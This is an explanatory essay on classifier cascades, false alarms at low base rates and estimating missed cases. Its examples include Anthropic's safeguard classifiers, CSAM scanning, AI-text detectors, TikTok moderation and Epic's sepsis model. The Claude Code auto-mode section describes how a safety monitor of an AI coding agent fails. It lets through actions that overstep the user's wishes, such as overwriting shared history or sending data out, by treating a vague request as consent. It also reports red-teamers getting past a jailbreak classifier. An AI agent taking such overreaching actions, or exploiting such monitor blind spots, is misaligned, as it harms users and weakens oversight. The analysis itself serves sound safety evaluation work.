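| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The headline saving of about 40-fold is the drop from 150 to 3.5, measured against the single classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Against the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. Part of the 40-fold saving comes from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, which had already cut the compute for checking every exchange to a third. The cascade accounts for the remaining saving of roughly 14-fold, fairly close to the 18-fold that the cost formula predicts for a first stage that uses no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges.

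The cascade of two language models shows why the first stage has to use so little compute. Its first stage used about a third as much compute as its second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. By the formula, the average compute was $1/3 + 1/10$, or 43% of the second stage's. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on less traffic would therefore have saved little, but replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of the compute.

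The evidence on what the system misses is more limited. Testers whom Anthropic invited to defeat it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which Cunningham and colleagues present as the lowest rate of the four systems. But at the rate they found for the cascade of two language models, the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two, so finding one is consistent with no improvement. The result does suggest that the large saving didn't make the system much easier to defeat.

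Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the stages err on different cases, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests. The Haiku-based classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's scores than with those of a smaller language model. Combining the Haiku-based classifier with the probe also reduced misses by much more than combining it with the smaller model. They chose the weights for each combination on the same test data, which probably makes the results look a little better than they should. It is still plausible that the probe and the other classifiers miss different cases, because the probe works from activations and the others work from text.

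### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands. By default it asks the user for permission first, but in auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead. Nobody reviews an approval from the classifier's second stage before the command runs, so that stage makes the final decision on the actions it receives.

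According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, both stages use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same input: the user's messages and the agent's actions. The first stage has instructions to lean towards blocking and answers with a single token. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons in writing before answering. The model can reuse nearly all of its earlier processing of the input, which reduces the computation the second stage needs.

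Anthropic's own tests gave these results:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from staff use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms it received, but it also released some dangerous actions. In the test of real overstepping actions, 93.4% reached the second stage and 83% of the total remained blocked. The second stage therefore wrongly released about 11% of the dangerous actions it received, compared with about 4% in the synthetic test.

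These percentages rest on very few cases. The 17% miss rate is nine misses out of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic doesn't explain the first-stage rate of 6.6%, which doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52. If the first stage missed three or four actions, the second wrongly released five or six. The second stage sees only flagged actions, so it can only add misses, but the increase in the miss rate could easily be half or nearly double what Anthropic measured.

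In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Written reasoning gives the model more opportunity to justify treating such a request as permission. Anthropic says it has not found a change to the instructions that fixes the problem without doing more harm than good.

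If one checked action in a thousand were dangerous, a figure chosen only for illustration, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 actions and allow about ten more dangerous actions. A false alarm usually does little harm here because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach. But auto mode stops and asks the user after 20 refusals in a session. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, while at 0.4% it would take about 5,000. Using the first stage alone would therefore make long tasks impractical, though someone working on a system where one wrong command could be disastrous might still prefer it.

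Many actions never reach either stage, because fixed rules allow Claude Code to read files and to edit files inside the project folder without a check. These rules act as an earlier filter that takes even less compute, but the classifier can't catch a harmful action that they allow.

### GLiNER Guard

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a two-stage cascade for moderating users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. The first stage is an encoder with 147 million parameters, and the second is YuFeng-XGuard, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The encoder passes on any case in which its confidence falls below a threshold, whether it labeled the case safe or unsafe, so the larger model can correct some misses as well as false alarms.

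The developers tested five thresholds on PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark, and give exact results for the two highest. They report F1 scores, so the results don't show how much of each gain came from fewer misses and how much from fewer false alarms.

| System | Prompts handed on | F1 on prompts | Responses handed on | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | none | 66.2 | none | 49.1 |
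| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter model alone | all | 85.8 | all | 79.2 |

Claude's probe sent about one exchange in 18 to the second stage. This encoder has to send more than two prompts in five to the larger model to close 57% of the gap between them, and more than three in five to close 76%. Sending the same number of prompts at random might close roughly 43% and 62% of the gap, though these figures are approximate because F1 doesn't rise in a straight line. The encoder's confidence is therefore a useful but not very precise guide to which prompts it needs help with.

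The timings further weaken the case for the cascade. Handling one request at a time on an A100 chip, the encoder takes 20 milliseconds and the larger model takes 51, so the cascade saves processing time only if the encoder passes on less than about 61% of cases to the larger model. At the stricter threshold it passes on 62% of prompts, so the average time is 52 milliseconds, slightly longer than sending everything to the larger model, and the F1 is lower. At the looser threshold, the average is 42 milliseconds, about 18% less than with the larger model alone.

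A busy service would process many requests together, which might change the comparison. The encoder can handle up to 193.6 requests a second this way, but Minko and colleagues tested this only on encoders, so the saving under load is unknown. Improving the first stage may be a better use of effort. Their larger encoder, with 209 million parameters, scores 71.7 on prompts and 58.9 on responses by itself. It achieves about half of the looser cascade's gain on prompts and over 60% of its gain on responses, without passing any cases to a second stage.

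## False alarms when the thing sought is rare

The classifier in the earlier example catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test in which half the items were harmful, 99% of its flags were right. If only one item in 1,000 is harmful, the same error rates make more than 90% of its flags wrong.

Suppose a classifier screens a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 950 of the harmful items and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of the 10,940 flagged items, 950 are harmful, so precision is 8.7%. Of the 989,060 items it clears, 50 are harmful, or about one in 19,800.

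Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate. Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The chance that an item is harmful and the classifier flags it is $br$. The chance that an item is harmless and the classifier flags it anyway is $(1-b)f$. Precision is the harmful part of everything flagged:

$$P = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.00095}{0.00095 + 0.00999} \approx 8.7\%$$

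At two other base rates, the same classifier gives these results per million items:

| Base rate | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | Harmful share of cleared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 1 in about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 1 in about 19,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1 in about 198,000 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all items are harmless in all three cases, but there are fewer harmful items to catch. People often take a 1% false-alarm rate to mean that a flagged item is 99% certain to be harmful, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The 1% is the share of harmless items that get flagged, so it doesn't by itself give the chance that a flagged item is harmful.

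The same classifier can therefore be good enough to clear items and far too weak to accuse anyone. The claim about clearing needs some care, though. Much of the reassuring "one in 19,800" comes from the base rate, since a program that cleared everything would be wrong only once in 1,000. The classifier still lets through one harmful item in 20, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those 50 items can do. Fifty missed spam messages are a nuisance, but fifty missed bomb threats are not. (Estimating the number of misses in a real system is harder than it looks here, because nobody has labelled the cleared items.)

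### Getting to 90% precision

Improving the catch rate would barely help. If the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful items and still flagged 1% of harmless ones, precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To find the false-alarm rate that gives a chosen precision, rearrange the formula:

$$f = \frac{br(1-P)}{(1-b)P}$$

To reach 90% precision at a base rate of one in 1,000, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0106%, or one false alarm per 9,500 harmless items. In a million items, it could raise only 106 false alarms instead of 9,990. Raising the threshold might achieve that, but the classifier would usually miss many more harmful items.

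A second test can also reduce the share of flags that are false. Before any test, the odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 999. Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies those odds by $r/f$, which is 95 for this classifier, giving 95 to 999. If a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, its flag multiplies the odds by 95 again, to 9,025 to 999, or a probability of about 90%. In the million items, both tests flag about 902 harmful items and 100 harmless ones, but requiring both flags raises the number of harmful items missed from 50 to 98.

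Running the same classifier twice adds nothing, because a program that gives the same score to the same input will flag the same 9,990 harmless items again, and precision will stay at 8.7%. Most pairs of tests fall somewhere between making identical errors and making independent ones. If the second test flags half of the harmless items that the first flagged, 4,995 false alarms remain and precision reaches only about 15%.

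### Scanning private messages for abuse material

Few searches have a lower base rate than the search for child sexual abuse material in private messages. Companies that scan messages use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They also use classifiers to detect new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Users also report what they see.

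An exemption from EU privacy rules allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily. It lapsed in April 2026 after Parliament and the member states failed to agree on an extension, according to Kurier's *Nach gescheiterter Verlängerung*. By July, n-tv's *Meta & Co. dürfen in der EU bald wieder private Chats durchsuchen* (2026) reported that companies would soon be able to scan unencrypted messages again.

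The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects companies' own figures. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, about one in 370,000. The true base rate is probably somewhat higher, since Microsoft can count only the material it found.

At a base rate that low, even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. The Commission repeats a claim by Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection software, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The two figures are not equivalent, though both could be true on a test set in which roughly one item in ten was abuse material. On Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 9.6 million false alarms, and precision would be below 0.3% even if the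 classifier caught all the abuse material. To reach 99% precision on those items, it could raise only about 260 false alarms, or one per 37 million items.

That calculation doesn't show that real scanning has a precision of 0.3%. Companies can set much higher thresholds and accept more misses, and some publish the share of flags that human reviewers rejected:

| Company | What it used | Flags not confirmed, 2023 | Flags not confirmed, 2024 |
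|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matching | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
| Yubo, a social app for young people | Classifiers for new material and grooming | 20% | 13% |

These percentages are one minus precision, not false-alarm rates. They are lower for known files, as one would expect, because recognising a known file is much easier than judging a new one. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. At that rate, even Google's ten unconfirmed matches would be hard to explain as coincidences, though Google may have used other tools. Perhaps its reviewers disagreed with whoever put the original files on the list.

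Yubo's figures are respectable for a classifier, but they leave out the catch rate, so an outsider can't tell how much grooming the company missed to keep 87% of its flags correct. Review also can't undo the loss of privacy when a flag is wrong. If the 4,484 cases Yubo reported for 2024 are the confirmed ones, its moderators dismissed roughly 670 others, and each could have meant a stranger reading an innocent private conversation.

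Meta reports an error rate of 0.12% for 2024, calculated as the share of removed items that it later restored. This rate includes a mistaken removal only if somebody appealed and won, so it isn't comparable with the figures for Google and Yubo.

### Why half of Germany's reports led nowhere

The police figures look much worse. American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that forwards them to police around the world. Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025) said that German police received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and the other 48.3% were not. For 2023, the Bundestag (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports, just under half of the 180,287 that Germany told the Commission it had received.

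The share of irrelevant reports seems to have risen slightly since. The BKA's *Keine Entwarnung*, a press release from July 2026, says only that more than 100,000 reports were relevant in 2025. Security.NL's *Duitse politie* reports that most of that year's reports were irrelevant. It also reports that Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, counts 113,000 private photos, videos and chats wrongly shared with the German authorities. He calls more than half of the reports false alarms.

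The figures don't support that conclusion. The German total mixes matches to known files, classifier flags and reports from the public, and the police don't publish a breakdown. A report can also be irrelevant without any detection error, because companies report under American law and their own rules, while the BKA applies German law. Sweden likewise told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law. The 48% is therefore a fair measure of how many reports the police could not use, but a poor guide to how often a classifier was wrong.

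People also make mistaken reports. The complaints office of FSM, a German self-regulation body for online media, received 28,598 reports in 2025, and heise online's *Youth Protection 2025* puts their accuracy at 74%. Those reports cover public websites and several kinds of illegal content, so the comparison with NCMEC is only rough.

In one small Swiss case, automation was clearly the problem. The child-protection organisation Kinderschutz Schweiz runs a hotline that received 4,472 reports of web addresses in 2024 and 2,432 in 2025. It attributes the higher figure largely to a temporary wave of automated reports, and says the Swiss federal police found the reported content not criminally relevant. Because these reports concerned web addresses, they are weak evidence about the scanning of private messages.

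Defenders of scanning can point to results from the other half of the German reports. Kerstin Claus, the federal abuse commissioner, says in Sonntagsblatt's *Missbrauchsbeauftragte fordert Rückkehr zur Chatkontrolle* that investigators traced German internet connections in about 60,000 of the 2024 cases. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-protection groups, lists among its "myths" the idea that detecting new material produces many false positives. On Yubo's figures, one in five or one in eight flags was wrong. ECLAG might reasonably call that few if a flag is only a lead, though a defendant might reasonably disagree if it is treated as an accusation.

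### AI-text detectors and student discipline

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already had, added one in 2023. The company claims a false-alarm rate below 1% for documents in which the detector attributes more than a fifth of the text to AI. It has said it accepts missing about 15% of AI writing to keep the rate that low.

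AI-generated text is fairly common in student work. In the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, 18% of British undergraduates said that they had put it directly into assessed work. If 20% of essays contain such text, Turnitin's claimed rates would produce 170 correct flags and 8 false ones per 1,000 essays, a precision of about 95%. In a course where only 2% of essays contained it, precision would fall to 63%.

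Even when about 95% of flags are correct, about one flagged student in 22 is innocent. Vanderbilt University switched off the Turnitin detector in August 2023, noting that a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted the year before. A student who honestly writes 24 essays over a degree would have a 21% chance of at least one false flag if every essay carried the same independent 1% risk. In practice the risk probably clusters, so that most honest students are never flagged and a few, whose writing style happens to trigger the detector, are flagged several times.

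False-alarm rates in independent tests vary widely with the detector and the writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam before ChatGPT existed. The detectors flagged 61% of them on average. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested newer products on nearly 2,000 human-written passages. The best, Pangram, had false-alarm rates close to zero, while an older open-source detector performed badly. Their passages included news articles, reviews and CVs rather than student essays, and they did not test Turnitin. These results suggest that the technology has improved a great deal, but they do not show that any particular university's detector has a 1% false-alarm rate on its own students.

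The older study also shows why agreement from a second detector is weak evidence. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, about 20% of the total. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven should have wrongly flagged about 3% of essays at most. The detectors all tended to flag plain, predictable prose, so when one wrongly flagged an essay, the others were likely to do the same.

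### The accusations at Australian Catholic University

Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including every case in which the Turnitin report was the only evidence. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

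Those 1,500 cases aren't enough to calculate the detector's false-alarm rate, which also requires the number of honest essays the software screened. The quarter includes referrals that began with a lecturer's suspicion rather than a detector score. Some of the dismissed cases may also have involved cheating that the university couldn't prove, and some of the students whose cases it upheld may have been innocent but unable to prove it.

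ABC reported that one nursing student's transcript was marked "results withheld" for the six months the university took to clear her, while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university had asked accused students for their notes and internet search histories. The university says it never upheld a case on the detector's result alone, but a flag could still seriously harm an innocent student before anyone reached a decision.

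### When a flag is only a lead

Turnitin tells universities not to use its score as the only basis for action against a student, and the Commission expects human review to filter out false positives. Both argue that a flag is only a lead, so a false one wastes little more than a reviewer's time. That argument is sound in principle. In the million-item example, a flagged item has an 8.7% chance of being a true case, 87 times the chance for an item picked at random, and investigators often work with weaker leads.

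The defence holds only if nothing serious happens to the person before someone has examined the case. It fails for the withheld results in Australia. It may also fail for some account suspensions, since Meta's users appealed against action on about 254,500 items in 2023 and won back about 11,600 of them only after Meta had acted. Google is the only company for which the Commission lists systematic human review of suspected new material before reporting, and only in 2023. For known material, the Commission describes reviewers who audit matches, but they may not look at each one.

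The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the classifier, and the two uses differ most in how easily the reviewer can get it. A reviewer who opens a flagged photograph can usually see whether it shows abuse, although a teenager's age or another country's law may make the answer uncertain. A lecturer who rereads a flagged essay sees the same words the detector scored and can't reliably tell who wrote them. The lecturer would need other evidence, such as saved drafts or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. Without it, the lecturer's review does little to change the odds that the flag is right, and any accusation rests almost entirely on the flag.

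A reviewer who does have such evidence still needs to combine it with the right estimate of how likely a flagged student is to have used AI. The detector flags 1% of honest essays and few students on this course use AI, so a flag is less than 99% reliable. A reviewer who believes it is 99% reliable will treat a student's missing drafts as confirmation, and may forget that plenty of honest students don't keep drafts.

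The defence can also fail because there are too many flags to review. At two minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the example would take one person about 365 hours, including 333 hours spent on harmless items. heise online's *Sexual abuse* says that the number of automated reports already overwhelms BKA officials. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month after the EU exemption lapsed.

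Finally, everyone who receives a flag has to know that it is only a lead. In Baltimore County, the original gun alert brought in the police after reviewers had cancelled it, and a report can similarly gain authority as it passes between offices. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA, Germany's federal police, told a hosting company that it was distributing criminal abuse material. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not watched them, and the BKA admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked. Whatever first produced the report, the company received it as an accusation from the federal police, with no indication that nobody had checked the videos.

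## Measuring what the filter wrongly clears

Google and Yubo could count their false alarms because reviewers looked at the flagged cases and rejected some of them. Nobody routinely looks at the cases a filter clears, so nobody learns which were misses. In the million-item example, we know the classifier missed 50 harmful items only because we made up the numbers. The operator of a real filter has to search the cleared items for misses.

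### Why the catch rate looks too good

Suppose the operator of that classifier calculates its error rates from the reviewed cases alone. Reviewers examined 10,940 flagged items and confirmed that 950 were harmful. Because the classifier had flagged every item they reviewed, harmful or harmless, its catch rate comes out at 100% instead of 95%, and its false-alarm rate at 100% instead of 1%.

The error is harder to spot when someone has checked some of the cleared items. If moderators check a random tenth of them, they can expect to find about five of the 50 misses. Adding only those five to the 950 items the filter caught gives a catch rate of 950 in 955, or 99.5%. But each of the five stands for ten cleared items, so the right estimate is 50 misses and a catch rate of 95%.

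Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy shows whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. An older review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

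Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that, for each test result, researchers take the proportion of people with the disease among those doctors checked and use it to estimate the number of cases among those they didn't. Multiplying the five misses by ten is the simplest version of this correction.

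The correction works only if the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones that got the same result from the filter. Random selection ensures this, but complaints are a poor substitute because users report some misses and not others. They will report an abusive reply that the filter cleared, but the members of a private group where somebody sells drugs have no reason to report the seller. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore count the missed abuse and overlook the missed drug sales.

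Simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* showed that the correction also works poorly when there are few misses to find, which is a problem because a good filter has few misses.

Another approach is to follow the cleared cases over time, as breast-screening programmes do when they count cancers that appear between screening rounds. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had an angiogram, the more reliable test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of an embolism appeared later. Follow-up is better than no check, but it counts patients as healthy if their embolism never caused noticeable trouble.

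### TikTok's video filter

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses to moderate videos. The first stage, called a router, compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and sends those that look similar to the second stage. The second stage is a language model with about 7 billion parameters that can also process images. It answers yes or no with a single token.

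The router removed 97.5% of the videos, and the system as a whole did well in a live trial. Across 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic moderation actions rose by 41% on average, with increases ranging from 22% to 66%. Precision improved by 19%. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost at 1.5% of what it would take to run the large model on every video. (By the cost formula, passing on 2.5% of videos should cost at least 2.5%, so the two figures may describe different settings.)

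They also tested the large model on 50,000 videos that human annotators had labelled. Its best F1 score was 61, compared with 37 for an older kind of classifier. But all 50,000 videos came from those the router had passed to the second stage, so the test measures how well that stage judges the videos it receives. It doesn't measure how many violations were among the 97.5% of videos that the router removed, and the result could have been excellent even if the router had cleared half of all violations.

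The paper says that the router keeps "high recall" but gives no figure and instead cites a separate paper on the router's design. Its limitations section says that the router leaves "a risk of missed detection". The system's overall catch rate can't exceed the router's. On a platform with 100 million uploads a day, a router like this would clear 97.5 million. If one in 10,000 of those broke the rules, the router alone would miss 9,750 violations a day.

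The live trial provides some indirect evidence that the new system missed fewer violations than the old one. Actions and precision both rose, so the new system must have acted on more real violations. If both figures are relative increases, correct actions rose by roughly 68%. But the catch rate is unknown, because a rise from 10% to 17% would fit this result as well as a rise from 50% to 84%.

A search for misses could start with new kinds of violations, which the router seems most likely to clear because it looks for videos that resemble known ones. The large model may not help much with those either, because its moderation training examples came from videos that the router had forwarded.

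### Sampling the cleared cases

The remedy is to label some of the cases that the filter cleared:

1. Draw a random sample from everything the filter cleared over a fixed period.
2. Ask experts to label the sample without showing them the classifier's scores. Mixing in some flagged cases keeps them from assuming that everything they see is harmless.
3. Ask a second expert to check every apparent miss.
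4. Divide the number of misses by the size of the sample, and multiply by the number of cleared cases.
5. Calculate a confidence interval, which gives the range of totals that are reasonably compatible with the sample.

The second expert is needed because labelling mistakes can easily outnumber real misses. If the first expert wrongly labels one harmless item in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 20,000 will contain about 20 apparent misses that aren't real. In the running example, it would contain only one real miss. Labelling with a large language model to save money has the same problem.

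Suppose the experts label 20,000 of the 989,060 cleared items and find one miss. That suggests about 49 misses in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 276. Reviewers confirmed 950 harmful items among the flagged ones, so the best estimate of the catch rate is 95%, with an interval of about 77% to 99.9%. This sample is therefore too small to show whether the filter misses almost none of the harmful items or more than a fifth of them.

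The estimate of 49 is close to the true figure of 50 partly by luck. A sample of this size would contain no misses about 36% of the time. About 8% of the time it would contain three or more, giving an estimate of at least 148.

A larger sample narrows the interval only slowly. With 200,000 labels, the experts would expect to find about ten misses, and the interval would be roughly 24 to 91. Labeling that many items at two minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Even the sample of 20,000 would take 667 hours, nearly twice as long as reviewing every item the classifier flagged.

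If the experts find no misses, they can use the rule of three. Let $p$ be the true share of cleared cases that are misses, and $n$ the size of the sample. The chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no misses in 3,000 cases, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 cases with no misses.

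A limit of 1 in 1,000 can be too loose when harmful items are rare. Among 989,060 cleared items, it would allow up to 989 misses. The classifier caught 950 harmful items, so a clean sample of 3,000, meaning one in which experts find no misses, can't rule out that it missed more than half of them. A clean sample of 60,000 would limit the misses to about 49 and put the catch rate at 95% or better. But a classifier that misses 50 would pass that test only about one time in 20, because experts would find three misses in the sample on average. To pass reliably, a classifier has to miss considerably fewer than 50.

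### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

With random sampling, experts spend most of their time on items that are obviously harmless. If the classifier's scores are informative, misses should be more common just below the threshold, so it makes sense to sample more heavily there. The estimate of the miss rate then needs weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose the experts label 10,000 of the 50,000 highest-scoring cleared items, and 10,000 of the other 939,060. Each labeled item in the first group stands for 5 cleared items, and each in the second for about 94. If the experts find eight misses in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 8 × 5, or 40 misses. Without these weights, eight misses in 20,000 labeled items would give an estimate of 396.

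Eight misses are also much more useful than one for improving the classifier, since they may share a cause. But the sample is weak evidence about the classifier's confident mistakes. By the rule of three, finding no misses in a sample of 10,000 low-scoring items is compatible with up to 282 misses among all the low-scoring items. The operator still has to sample the low scores, because the classifier may give a very low score to a harmful item of an unfamiliar kind.

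### The elusion test

Lawyers have used this kind of sampling for years. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and files and hand over the relevant ones. Software sorts the documents, and lawyers never read most of those it rejects. To check the rejected pile, they use an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association for specialists in legal document searches, defines this test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole pile.

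Lawyers adopted the test because measuring the catch rate directly takes a lot of work. According to e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), a direct estimate to within five percentage points needs a random sample that contains about 400 relevant documents. If 1% of the documents are relevant, somebody has to read about 40,000 documents to find that many.

The elusion test needs fewer documents because it estimates only how many relevant documents are left in the rejected pile, not what share of all relevant documents the filter missed. According to the court's account on FindLaw of a 2023 dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 rejected documents and found two more that were relevant. If the pile held the 590,706 documents that the account mentions, this suggests that about 490 relevant documents remained in it, with an interval of roughly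 60 to 1,800. Missing 490 would be a minor flaw if the company had handed over 50,000 relevant documents, but a serious one if it had handed over 500.

The test also leaves out mistakes by the people who review the flagged documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make the catch rate look too high, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have marked relevant or irrelevant. In the running example, suppose the reviewers wrongly dismiss 95 of the 950 harmful items the classifier flagged. The whole system then catches 855 of 1,000 harmful items, or 85.5%, but an operator who counts the 855 confirmed items and estimates 50 misses from the cleared pile will calculate 94.5%.

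### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model updates each score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Researchers can look for cases the model missed because hospitals keep records on all their patients, including those who never triggered an alert.

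In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. It raised alerts in 18% of them but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The disagreement was partly about what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

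Later tests broadly confirmed the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two emergency departments in Houston. The model raised no alert in 138,702 visits, and 3,180 of those patients had sepsis. Since 97.7% of the patients it cleared did not have sepsis, an elusion test alone would have made the model look good. But when the researchers simulated an alert that went off at random, about 98% of the patients it cleared were also free of sepsis. Epic's model caught only 41% of sepsis cases over the whole hospital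 stay, and in half of those the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

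| Health system | Threshold | Precision | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and probably far fewer.

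Which cases a study counts matters as much as the threshold. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage. From a patient's point of view, the model missed those cases too, and counting them as misses would lower Michigan's catch rate from 60% to about 42%.

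Even here, some misses may go uncounted. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis was missed by both the model and the doctors was counted as not having it. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and drugs that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

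Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that second problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the new version without showing its scores to staff. They tested it on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, using three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, so what counts as a miss can determine whether the same scores look good or excellent.

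### When a measured rate stops applying

A catch rate measured this year may not hold next year, though it doesn't always fall quickly. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over about five and a half months, but their model was trained on their own hospitals' records and tested during a fairly ordinary period.

COVID-19 was a much harsher test. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's model. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

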